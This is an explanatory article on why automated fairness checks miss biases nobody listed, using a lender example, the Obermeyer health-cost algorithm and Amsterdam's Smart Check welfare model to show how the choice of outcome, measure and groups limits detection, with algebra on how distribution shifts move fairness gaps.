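# Automated search for unforeseen bias in deployed machine learning systems

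## The question and the concepts it needs

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats people, or in how often it makes mistakes about them. Lenders, hospitals, courts and employers use machine learning models, which are programs that learn from past records to predict something about a new case. Such a model can serve one group worse than another without anybody intending it, so some organisations run automated checks for bias. The designer of a check lists the groups and measures it will cover when building it. The check then runs for months or years while the applicants, the model and the conditions of use change. People disagree about how far such a check can find biases that nobody listed.

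A hypothetical lender uses a model to predict whether applicants will default. It still lends to applicants the model flags as likely defaulters, but at a higher interest rate. Each month, a script looks at borrowers who repaid in full and compares the share of men the model had flagged with the share of women. For two years the shares differ by less than one percentage point. Then the lender starts lending to seasonal farm workers, who are paid in a few large sums between June and October. The model was trained on people with monthly salaries, and it flags most of the farm workers, though nearly all of them repay. About half are women, so the wrong flags raise both shares by nearly the same amount, and the difference stays below one point. The script works correctly, but it compares only men with women, so it does not detect that farm workers are being wrongly charged higher rates.

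Something similar happens with more elaborate checks. Auditors often monitor a model with explanation methods such as TreeSHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found on benchmark, synthetic and real-world data that these estimates can stay steady while wrong flags rise sharply for protected groups.

### Detectors and what they can report

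A detector is any automated procedure that reports bias in another system, whether it runs once or continuously. A monitor is a detector that runs alongside a deployed system and updates its report as decisions arrive, as the lender's script does. An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria. The system's owner or an outsider may carry it out, once or repeatedly, and detectors may be only part of it.

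The script prints a gap, which is the difference between two groups in a chosen measure. Here, sex is the protected attribute, a characteristic on which law or policy forbids unequal treatment. The outcome, also called the label in machine learning texts, is default or repayment. The model learns to predict the outcome, and people later check its predictions against what actually happened.

A detector's search space is the set of groups, attributes and measures it can report on. The lender's script has about the smallest search space possible, with one attribute, two groups and one measure. Such a narrow search space is not unusual. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes standard practice as picking a metric, computing it as a single number on a test set, and comparing that number with a fixed threshold.

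### The measures, from one table

A confusion matrix crosses what a model predicted with what then happened. Suppose that in the year before the farm workers came, the lender had 1,000 male and 1,000 female borrowers:

| | Men who defaulted | Men who repaid | Women who defaulted | Women who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 720 | 30 | 810 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 100 | 900 |

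The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model flagged anyway. For men it is 80 out of 800, for women 90 out of 900, so 10% for both. This is the measure in the lender's script. The true positive rate is the share of actual defaulters whom the model flagged: 140 of 200 men and 70 of 100 women, again equal at 70%. A model with equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups satisfies equalised odds, a criterion from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In symbols:

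P(flag | woman, outcome) = P(flag | man, outcome), for each of the two outcomes.

Statistical parity requires only that decision rates be equal across groups, whatever the outcomes. The model does not satisfy it, because it flagged 220 of 1,000 men (22%) and 160 of 1,000 women (16%).

The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly. It has the same numerator as the false positive rate, but its denominator is everyone the model flagged. The rate is 36% for men (80 of 220) and 56% for women (90 of 160). The same model in the same year therefore shows no gap, a six-point gap or a twenty-point gap, depending on the measure. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, connect the choice of denominator to a point of view. Error rates among people with the same outcome matter to a borrower who will repay and wants the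 same chance as any other such borrower. The false discovery rate is closer to the loan officer's position, because when deciding, the officer knows the flag but not the outcome.

Hardt and colleagues preferred equalised odds partly because a perfect predictor always satisfies it, whereas statistical parity rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups default at different rates. But computing statistical parity doesn't require waiting for outcomes, and Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say this is why many legal and professional frameworks adopt it. They also prove that both criteria can hold together only if the groups have equal rates of the outcome or the classifier is random. In their invented mortgage example, 10% of younger applicants and 33% of more experienced workers repay on time. The bank preselects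 30% of the future repayers and 30% of the others in both age groups, which satisfies both criteria but makes the model no better than random selection.

### What changes after deployment

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) classifies shifts by which part of the data changes.

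In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome holds. For example, an economic trend may alter what applicants earn, while a person with a given income and history remains as likely to default as before. In label shift, the frequency of the outcome changes, as when a disease is more common in one region than in another. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so the same inputs now predict a different outcome. Barrainkua and colleagues mention patients whose illness progresses differently because of a new medication. In demographic shift, the mix of groups changes, as when the share of women among applicants rises.

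Most shifts in practice combine several of these kinds, and they can affect groups unequally. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case in which the outcome becomes more common in one group but not in another, while the distribution of inputs among people with the same group and outcome stays the same. In an extreme demographic shift, a group absent from the original data appears, as *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) illustrates. The farm workers were a new group with a new pattern of pay. The relation between inputs and outcomes probably changed as well, since three months without income means less for them than for a salaried clerk. Each kind of shift changes some measures but not others.

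An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike the data used to train the model. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives the example of a model that learns a sine wave from points between −π and π and predicts badly outside that range. A well-designed model would signal rising uncertainty there, but the signal is not dependable. Valdenegro-Toro gave pictures of clothing to a model trained only on handwritten digits, and the model classified some of them with very little uncertainty. A model can likewise flag a farm worker's application wrongly but with high confidence.

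Terminology varies across the literature. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, apply "out-of-distribution" to a whole data set whose distribution differs from the original. They use "semantic shift" for a changed relation between inputs and outcome, as when a classifier for cats and dogs is given a fox. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), "out-of-distribution" covers new classes such as the fox, for which the model should make no prediction.

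### Bias that arises in use

*Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) divides bias by its source, and *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) summarises the three kinds. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who build the system, and usually exists before the system does. For instance, software designers sometimes unknowingly write programs that suit males better. Technical bias comes from solving design problems. One example is a computerised punch-card voting system with extensive written instructions, on which less educated voters were more likely to spoil their ballots. Emergent bias appears only once real people use the system, usually some time after the design is finished, because knowledge, the user population or cultural values have changed. For example, American educational software that rewards competitive play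 disadvantages pupils from cultures that prize cooperation.

Friedman and colleagues thought designers could almost always identify preexisting and technical bias when they create or introduce a system. Emergent bias, by contrast, does not exist yet when someone picks the groups and measures, which makes the question about detectors hard. Taking more care with those choices would help only to a limited extent. The workshop's advice was to write down the intended users and contexts, so that when these change, somebody can warn the new users.

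Friedman and Nissenbaum counted something as bias only if it was both systematic and unfair, but a detector measures only the systematic part. For this reason, Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, separates the neutral, statistical sense of the word from the moral one. A six-point gap in the lender's flags is bias in the statistical sense, but deciding whether it is unfair requires a further judgement.

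Stinson also finds the categories too coarse. Street Bump was a smartphone app that sensed bumps during car rides and reported them to a system for allocating road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones. The resulting bias could be called preexisting (phones were already unequally distributed), technical (the app needed certain phones) or emergent (the actual users differed from the expected ones). For someone building a detector, the origin of the bias matters less than whether the harm falls inside the search space.

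### Four meanings of "beyond its design"

When people ask whether a detector can find bias beyond its design, they may have any of four situations in mind.

In case (a), a listed gap changes size. Next March, the lender's script might print a gap of nine points where it has always printed less than one. Nobody would have predicted the number or the month, but the designer did provide for the comparison. Researchers use the term "fairness drift" for a change in a gap over time after deployment. The main task is to distinguish drift from chance early enough to act.

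In case (b), which includes the farm workers, nobody has listed the harmed group, but somebody could define it from recorded data. The lender's files hold the date of every salary payment, so anyone who thought to search for applicants with fewer than six paydays a year could find them. Combinations of listed attributes can also hide a group. Mitchell and colleagues cite Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed lawsuits by black women, who could not prove sex discrimination because white women had not suffered it, and could not prove race discrimination alone either.

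Case (c) concerns an attribute that no field records but that the inputs still reveal. Names are the plainest example. Stinson calculated from 2000 United States census data that 6.8% of people identifying as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. When Toronto-area school boards filled online classes in alphabetical order and ran short of teachers, pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start. Tone and dialect work in a similar way. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) cites work in which language models made racist associations from dialect alone. If the lender added a box for applicants to explain why they want the loan, its model could start reacting to how people write, which no field records.

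In case (d), the recorded outcome is wrong or the standard of unfairness has changed. Suppose the lender's payment system rejects transfers from one small bank and logs them as missed payments. The model learns to flag that bank's customers, and the lender counts those flags as correct whenever it computes error rates from its own records. Mitchell and colleagues describe a real example in pretrial risk assessment, where re-arrest stands in for crime, so groups whom the police arrest more readily appear to commit more crime. The standard can also change, as when one pretrial tool began to disregard a defendant's past failures to appear in court after a set period, in the name of fairness. That was a decision about what may count against a person, and no gap in the old measure would have revealed it.

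### Two opening positions

A fixed procedure can return findings that nobody foresaw. A program given twenty yes-or-no fields can form groups by requiring yes, requiring no or ignoring each field. There are 3²⁰ such combinations, about 3.5 billion, and a programmer can write the rule that generates them in a few lines without having any particular group in mind. If the program returns "renters under thirty with irregular pay", it has found a group the programmer did not list.

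Ferrara's thesis gives a less obvious example. A model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel and the decision rates come out equal. Ferrara's procedure trains a second classifier to guess the protected attribute using only each feature's contribution to each decision. If it does better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently, and nobody had to specify beforehand which features to suspect.

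The opposite position is that someone chose the space that each search covers. A person picked the twenty fields, and someone must specify which protected attribute Ferrara's classifier predicts. Mitchell and colleagues point out that before anyone computes a fairness measure, somebody has already settled the goal of the system, the population it covers, the available decisions, the outcome and the groups. A lender may treat its applicants evenly and still have driven some people away before they applied, and a detector that reads only applications will miss them. Hardt and colleagues prove that tests using only the prediction, the group and the outcome cannot distinguish certain situations that people might judge very differently. The statistics in those situations are identical, so more data of the same kind would not help.

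The first side can answer that people can choose where to look without knowing what they will find, which is why surveys and experiments can surprise them. The second side can accept this and still worry about harms outside the search space, because these produce no wrong number for anyone to notice. The lender's manager, for example, sees the same small difference every month. Much therefore depends on whether a system can widen its own search space, by proposing a group, attribute or measure that its designers left out, or whether a person must first suspect something each time.

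## Choosing the outcome, the measure and the groups

The choices of outcome, measure and groups each prevent a detector from finding some biases. Two cases show how this happens, because outsiders obtained enough data to examine the original choices. One is a health care algorithm used across the United States, and the other is a welfare model that the city of Amsterdam spent years trying to make fair.

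### The outcome: cost or illness

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. This care is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one at a large academic hospital, with records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

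The software uses one year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what a patient will cost in the next year. Cost was an ordinary choice of outcome. Insurers already hold the data, the programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries graded the ten most widely used algorithms on how well they predicted cost.

If the hospital had run a monitor alongside the software, the obvious design would have compared predicted cost with actual cost, by race. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Patients with the same score cost about the same whatever their race, so the monitor would have reported no fault, however long it ran. A monitor for statistical parity would have been even more misleading, because it would have shown the software favoring Black patients.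 They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the software picked them for a benefit about 1.6 times as often as White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the score with health records for the predicted year, including diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function than White patients with the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Earlier research suggests several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic, lower trust in doctors and different treatment by doctors. The software had learned this spending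 pattern accurately, so a more accurate cost model would have kept the bias.

To measure the effect, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers separately tested replacing cost with closer measures of need, by training new models in the same way on different outcomes, and found a smaller effect. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The simulation could use illnesses that patients turned out to have, whereas a model must predict them from the previous year's claims, which probably explains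 part of the difference. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, mistakenly credit the simulated rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

Even the smaller effect is nearly a doubling, and it came with little loss of predictive power. The highest-risk patients accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the cost model and 12.1% under the illness model. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. An index combining cost with health then reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores by 84%.

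Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could have noticed the bias, but they corrected very little of it. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random at the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

A program can do part of what the researchers did. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a tool its developers tried on the same problem. They gave it data on 1,024 patients, balanced by race, with total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as candidate outcomes, and they report that it can identify the least distorted outcome from a sample of that size. The tool only ranks outcomes that people supply, so someone still had to think of using illness instead of cost and find a record of it.

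Sometimes there is no such record. When arrests stand in for crimes, as in pretrial risk assessment, nobody has an unbiased count of the crimes. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, point out that even the false positive rate is then in doubt. The hospital had a second source to check against, and the lender whose payment system logs one bank's transfers as missed could ask that bank for its records, but a police force has much less to check against.

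Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that audits start too late. If the institution has already chosen its objective, an audit of error rates can certify the wrong one. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why each proxy represents the underlying goal. Such a record would at least have shown that cost was being used as a proxy for need, and somebody might have objected.

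### The measure: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Every application for welfare in Amsterdam goes to a caseworker, who can pass it to investigators if something looks wrong. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. It scored applications on 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged those scoring above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy". It did not use gender, nationality or age as features. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more faulty applications, without bias against vulnerable groups.

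Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results from an unusually open arrangement. The city handed over the code and documentation, ran the journalists' tests on its own protected data, and returned the totals. For the original model, the test set gave these figures:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
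| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The false positive share is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of people in the group. The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treats Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant is more often a mistake. A monitor that tracked only the false discovery rate would have warned the city about bias against Dutch applicants.

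The disagreement comes from the difference in base rates, meaning the proportion of each group whose applications really were investigation-worthy. These can be calculated from the table. The false positive share is the number of false positives divided by the size of the whole group, while the false positive rate divides the same number by only the people whose applications were in order. Dividing the share by the rate therefore gives the proportion in order, which is 17.68/43.88, or 40%, for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70/25.86, or 53%, for Dutch applicants. Subtracting these from 100% gives base rates of about 60% and 47%.

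Write p for the base rate, FPR and TPR for the false and true positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the proportion of flags that are right, which is one minus the false discovery rate. Among flagged people, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1−PPV)/PPV. The false positive rate spreads the wrong flags over a fraction 1−p of the group, and the true positive rate spreads the right flags over a fraction p. Putting these together gives

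FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The false positive rate is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or 44%, for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or 26%, for Dutch applicants. If a third of flags had been wrong in both groups and the model had caught half of the faulty applications in each, the first factor would still differ, so the false positive rates would be 37% and 22%. As long as the base rates differ, a model that makes some errors and some correct flags cannot have all three quantities equal across the groups.

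COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, became famous for the same conflict. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Buyl and De Bie cite later proofs that no tool can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates, except in trivial cases such as perfect prediction.

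The base rates in these formulas depend on the chosen outcome. Amsterdam trained and tested Smart Check on past investigations, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled non-Dutch applications as worth investigating more often than Dutch ones, some of the difference between 60% and 47%, and some of the conflict between the measures, would come from their bias rather than a real difference between the groups, and we cannot tell from the table how much.

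### Must closing one gap widen another?

Lighthouse Reports claims more than the proofs show. It compares fairness work to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another when base rates differ. This claim can be checked with the city's own numbers. Suppose the city kept the model but cancelled some flags on non-Dutch applicants by lottery. Nobody would recommend this as policy, since it treats people differently by nationality and lets faulty applications through. But a lottery removes right and wrong flags in the same proportion, so the false discovery rate does not change.

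| | Flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch applicants | 34.6% | 44.4% | 25.9% | 39.6% |
| Non-Dutch, all flags kept | 53.0% | 59.2% | 43.9% | 33.3% |
| Non-Dutch, 75% of flags kept | 39.8% | 44.4% | 32.9% | 33.3% |
| Non-Dutch, 59% of flags kept | 31.3% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 33.3% |

Several gaps can shrink together without widening another. Cancelling a quarter of the flags reduces the gap in flagging rates from 18 points to 5 and the gap in false positive rates from 18 to 7. It also closes the gap in true positive rates, and no gap in the table grows. Cancelling 59% of the flags makes the false positive rates equal but opens a gap in true positive rates, because the model then flags 35% of faulty non-Dutch applications and 44% of faulty Dutch ones. A better model could also shrink several gaps at once. A perfect model would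 make no errors in either group, and its flagging rates would differ by 13 points, less than the original 18.

The proofs show only that the gaps can't all be brought to zero. How much one gap can shrink without widening the others depends on the model and the data, so someone has to calculate it. A detector can easily report all the measures, since they come from the same four counts, but it can't determine which of them the city should treat as a fault.

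### The groups: nationality and parenthood

Amsterdam chose the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation does real harm and that every group should carry an equal part of that burden, and they thought the false discovery rate focused too much on the model's efficiency. The choice is defensible, but equal shares can hide unequal risks for applicants whose papers are in order. If both groups on the test set had a false positive share of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant whose papers were in order would still face a 34% chance of a flag, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. This is because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had their papers in order, so the wrongful flags would be spread over a smaller part of that group.

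The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city ran the same count on its human caseworkers, which few organisations do before deploying a model. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

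To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. Among applications that merited investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among applications that had no faults. This weakened the association in the training data between the features of non-Western applicants and faults. When the city tested the retrained model, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. The city did not try to correct the other differences, and the one between men and women remained.

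When Lighthouse Reports asked for results for more groups and on more measures, it found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had also grown substantially. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they were now at a greater disadvantage. A spokesperson later told the journalists that the city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

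The city already had the data to find this, since it could run the test as soon as somebody asked. It also had reason to test parenthood. Amsterdam had once used a scorecard that treated parenthood as a risk factor for fraud, and the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefits fraud. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes make a similar point in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* about Rotterdam, whose discontinued welfare model disproportionately affected migrant mothers. They argue that anyone who had examined the model's categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare could have identified the bias before the city used the model.

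That is an argument for better human foresight, which has a poor record. Buyl and De Bie report that companies with established procedures for handling bias can apply them only to biases they have anticipated. They relay one technology worker's description of how other biases come to light: "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Parenthood was a recorded attribute that nobody had listed, and a program that tries every recorded field has its best chance of finding a bias in such cases. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised a harder problem in a letter to officials. He wrote that balancing the model by migration background would not protect migrant women in particular, and that balancing it for migrant women would not protect those in certain postcodes.

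### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports and from April to July according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In late November the responsible alderman told the council that he was stopping the pilot.

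This is partly because the training data came from past investigations. More than half of the applications in it were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the beneficiary population. A model trained on such data gives ordinary applicants scores that are too high, so a cut-off of 0.56 flags too many of them. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

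Nobody has explained the reversal. The low cut-off may have contributed, since moving a cut-off need not affect all groups equally, but Lighthouse Reports treats the new bias as a separate and less straightforward problem. The applicants may have differed from those of 2021, or the reweighting may have overcorrected on new data. The pilot was also biased against the same groups as the caseworkers, women and Dutch nationals, which may be a coincidence. The difference between women and men could also be due to chance. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged, and an unbiased model would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, chance would be a much weaker explanation.

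The register entry, last edited in September 2025, gives the model's status as "out of use" but still lists as an advantage that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. After the pilot, the city went back to its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a decision in favour of a biased process. De Zwart objected to the choice of outcome and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare and never apply.

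### Who may make these choices

Amsterdam's officials themselves chose the measure and the groups and judged when a gap was small enough. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that under European Union law such judgements belong to courts and regulators, and that nobody can make them once for all systems. They mainly discuss indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A claimant has to show who is worse off, compared with whom, how seriously, and on what evidence. Judges decide each point case by case, which Wachter and colleagues call contextual equality.

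A script needs a threshold, a population and a list of groups before it can run, but the case law offers little guidance on choosing them. The European Court of Justice describes the required gap in phrases like "considerably more" women than men. In one case it was enough that women made up 80% of those affected, while one of the Court's advocates general thought 60% would probably be too few. In another, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a two-year employment requirement, and the Court found the difference too small, though a smaller gap can count if it persists for years. The right population also varies. The Court rejected figures on part-time work in Berlin because the disputed rule covered all of Germany. When it considered which groups to compare, it refused to recognise a combination of age and sexual orientation as a separate ground of discrimination.

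Wachter and colleagues think this flexibility is valuable and intentional. A developer who writes a threshold into code makes a judge's decision without a judge's democratic standing. A company free to choose its own metric can also choose the one that makes its system look best.

They are equally critical of courts that rely on intuition. Judges have often asked only whether the protected group forms a majority of the people a rule harms. This test works tolerably for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. A company with 100 white and 10 black employees could harm all ten black employees and still pass the test if it also harmed ten white employees.

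Their proposal is a standard statistic called conditional demographic disparity. Calculating it starts with sorting people into sets that share some relevant attribute R. Within each set, let D be the protected group's share of the people who lost out and A its share of the people who benefited. A set shows a disparity if D is greater than A. The classic illustration is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973, when the university accepted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants. In figures for six departments, women made up 46% of those rejected and 32% of those admitted. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most people of either sex. With department as R, and the shares averaged across departments in proportion to their number of applicants, women made up 40% of those rejected and 42% of those admitted.

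This statistic compares decisions and needs no record of who deserved what, so a wrong outcome label does not enter the calculation directly, but the same error can enter through the choice of R. If the hospital had compared only patients with similar spending, the racial disparity in care management would probably have looked small, whereas comparing patients with similar numbers of illnesses would have revealed it. Wachter and colleagues accept that the choice of R also depends on context, and they leave both R and the threshold to the courts. They therefore want the statistic to show the size of a disparity without a verdict of pass or fail.

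One reply to the contextual argument, which Wachter and colleagues make themselves, is that fixed statistics catch things that people miss. Someone turned away by a prejudiced employer may well sense the prejudice, but an applicant whose CV a program has filtered out sees nothing and so has no reason to go to court. A judge may know from experience that rules about part-time work affect women, but has no similar intuition about the effects of using browsing history. Wachter and colleagues conclude that only regular testing in advance will reveal this kind of discrimination, and they describe the result as an early warning system for judges and regulators to interpret.

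Both cases support this view. Doctors saw the scored patients for years but corrected almost none of the bias, which a count of illnesses by race revealed. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to replace them. But that measurement could not have revealed any bias involving parents, because the city had not included them in it.

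## Working out which changes in use will move the measure

Amsterdam learned only from its pilot that the corrected model was biased in the opposite direction. Designers can predict some changes in a gap before deployment. Once they have chosen the outcome, the measure and the groups, they can use simple algebra to work out which changes in use can move the gap and which harmful changes will not trigger an alarm.

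### The outcome becomes more common in one group

Suppose the lender's model flags 80% of future defaulters and 20% of future repayers, among men and women alike, and that 30% of each group default. The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags. It combines the defaulters whom the model catches with the repayers whom it flags by mistake. With p for the base rate,

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

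The selection rate for both groups is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. Then a recession hits industries that mostly employ women, and the women's base rate rises to 50%. The model still flags 80% of the women who default and 20% of those who repay, so their selection rate rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%. This breaks statistical parity, with a gap of 12 points, but equalised odds holds because neither error rate has changed. The women's false discovery rate falls from 37% to 20%, since more of the flagged women default. A lender that monitored all three measures would get an alarm for statistical parity because the model flags women more often, and another for the false discovery rate because its flags on men are more often wrong, but none for equalised odds.

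The second form of the equation shows how sensitive parity is to base rates. Each extra point of base rate raises the selection rate by TPR − FPR points, or 0.6 points here. This slope is zero for a model that guesses at random, and it grows as the model gets better at separating defaulters from repayers.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that the measures divide in this way in general. They assume that the shift doesn't change the spread of inputs among people with the same group and outcome. Women who default after the recession, for example, must have the same spread of incomes and histories as women who defaulted before it. Each error rate is an average over people with the same group and outcome, so under this assumption it stays the same however the base rates change. Selection rates follow a straight line as the base rate changes, and false discovery rates follow a curve. Equal selection rates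 stay equal only if the model is uninformative in both groups, or if the change in base rate multiplied by the slope is the same for each. It isn't enough for both base rates to grow by the same proportion. With a slope of 0.6, doubling base rates of 10% and 20% adds 6 points to one selection rate and 12 to the other.

They tested this first on artificial data, moving the two base rates from 10% and 70% to 70% and 10%. The gap in equalised odds, which they defined as the sum of the two error-rate gaps, stayed at about 0.03. The parity gap ranged from almost zero to more than 0.2, close to the formula's predictions. They then resampled American census records so that high incomes became more or less common among men and women. An unadjusted model had a parity gap of 0.149 with base rates of 20% and 25%, and 0.216 with base rates of 8% and 45%. Both experiments changed only how many people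 of each group and outcome were present, which is the kind of change the formula assumes. The results therefore confirm the algebra but don't show how often real shifts behave this way. The paper gives no results for the tests it describes on COMPAS and medical spending data.

Asiaee and Aryan also restored parity on the artificial data by giving each group its own threshold. The parity gap fell from 0.106 to 0.020, but the gap in equalised odds rose from 0.029 to about 0.15. A lender that corrected its model this way would stop the alert on parity but trigger one on equalised odds.

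### The same inputs lead to different outcomes

The assumption fails if the recession causes defaults among women whose applications look as sound as before. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 women would have defaulted before the recession, and that the model flags 240 of them and 140 of the other 700. Then 200 of those 700, chosen at random, lose their jobs and default as well. The model had flagged 40 of them. It has therefore flagged 280 of the 500 defaulters, so its true positive rate has dropped from 80% to 56%. It has wrongly flagged 100 of the 500 women who repay, so its false positive rate is still 20%.

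The base rate has again risen from 30% to 50%, but with the opposite effect on the two measures. The model still flags 380 women, so statistical parity holds, but the true positive rate is now 24 points lower for women than for men. If the model predicted illness instead of default, it would now miss 44% of the sick women and 20% of the sick men, and a monitor for statistical parity would not raise an alert.

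Concept shift, a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, can't by itself move a group's selection rate, because that rate depends only on the model and the group's inputs. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which several measures can't move. The parity gap can't move if the inputs within each group keep the same distribution. The gap in equalised odds can't move if the inputs keep the same distribution among people who share both group and outcome. If a condition fails, the measure may or may not move.

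Concept shift can also happen without any change in people's circumstances. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the views of an expert group hosted by the British medicines regulator. The causes they list include revised diagnostic criteria and the move to a new edition of the international disease codes. After such a change, a patient who did not previously count as ill may now do so, even with the same test results.

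### The inputs change

Covariate shift, in which only the inputs change, can move almost any measure. Imagine a model that sees only whether a borrower's income is low or high, and flags everyone whose income is low. Of the low earners 60% default, and of the high earners 10%. The share of women with low incomes then falls from half to 30%:

| Women with low incomes | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
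|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 86% | 31% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 72% | 16% | 40% |

If men's incomes stay as they were, a gap opens between men and women in each of the first three rates. The true positive rate falls because a larger share of the women who default now have high incomes, and the model never flags them. The false discovery rate stays at 40% only because everyone flagged is in the same income band. If the flagged women came from several bands with different risks, that rate would usually change too.

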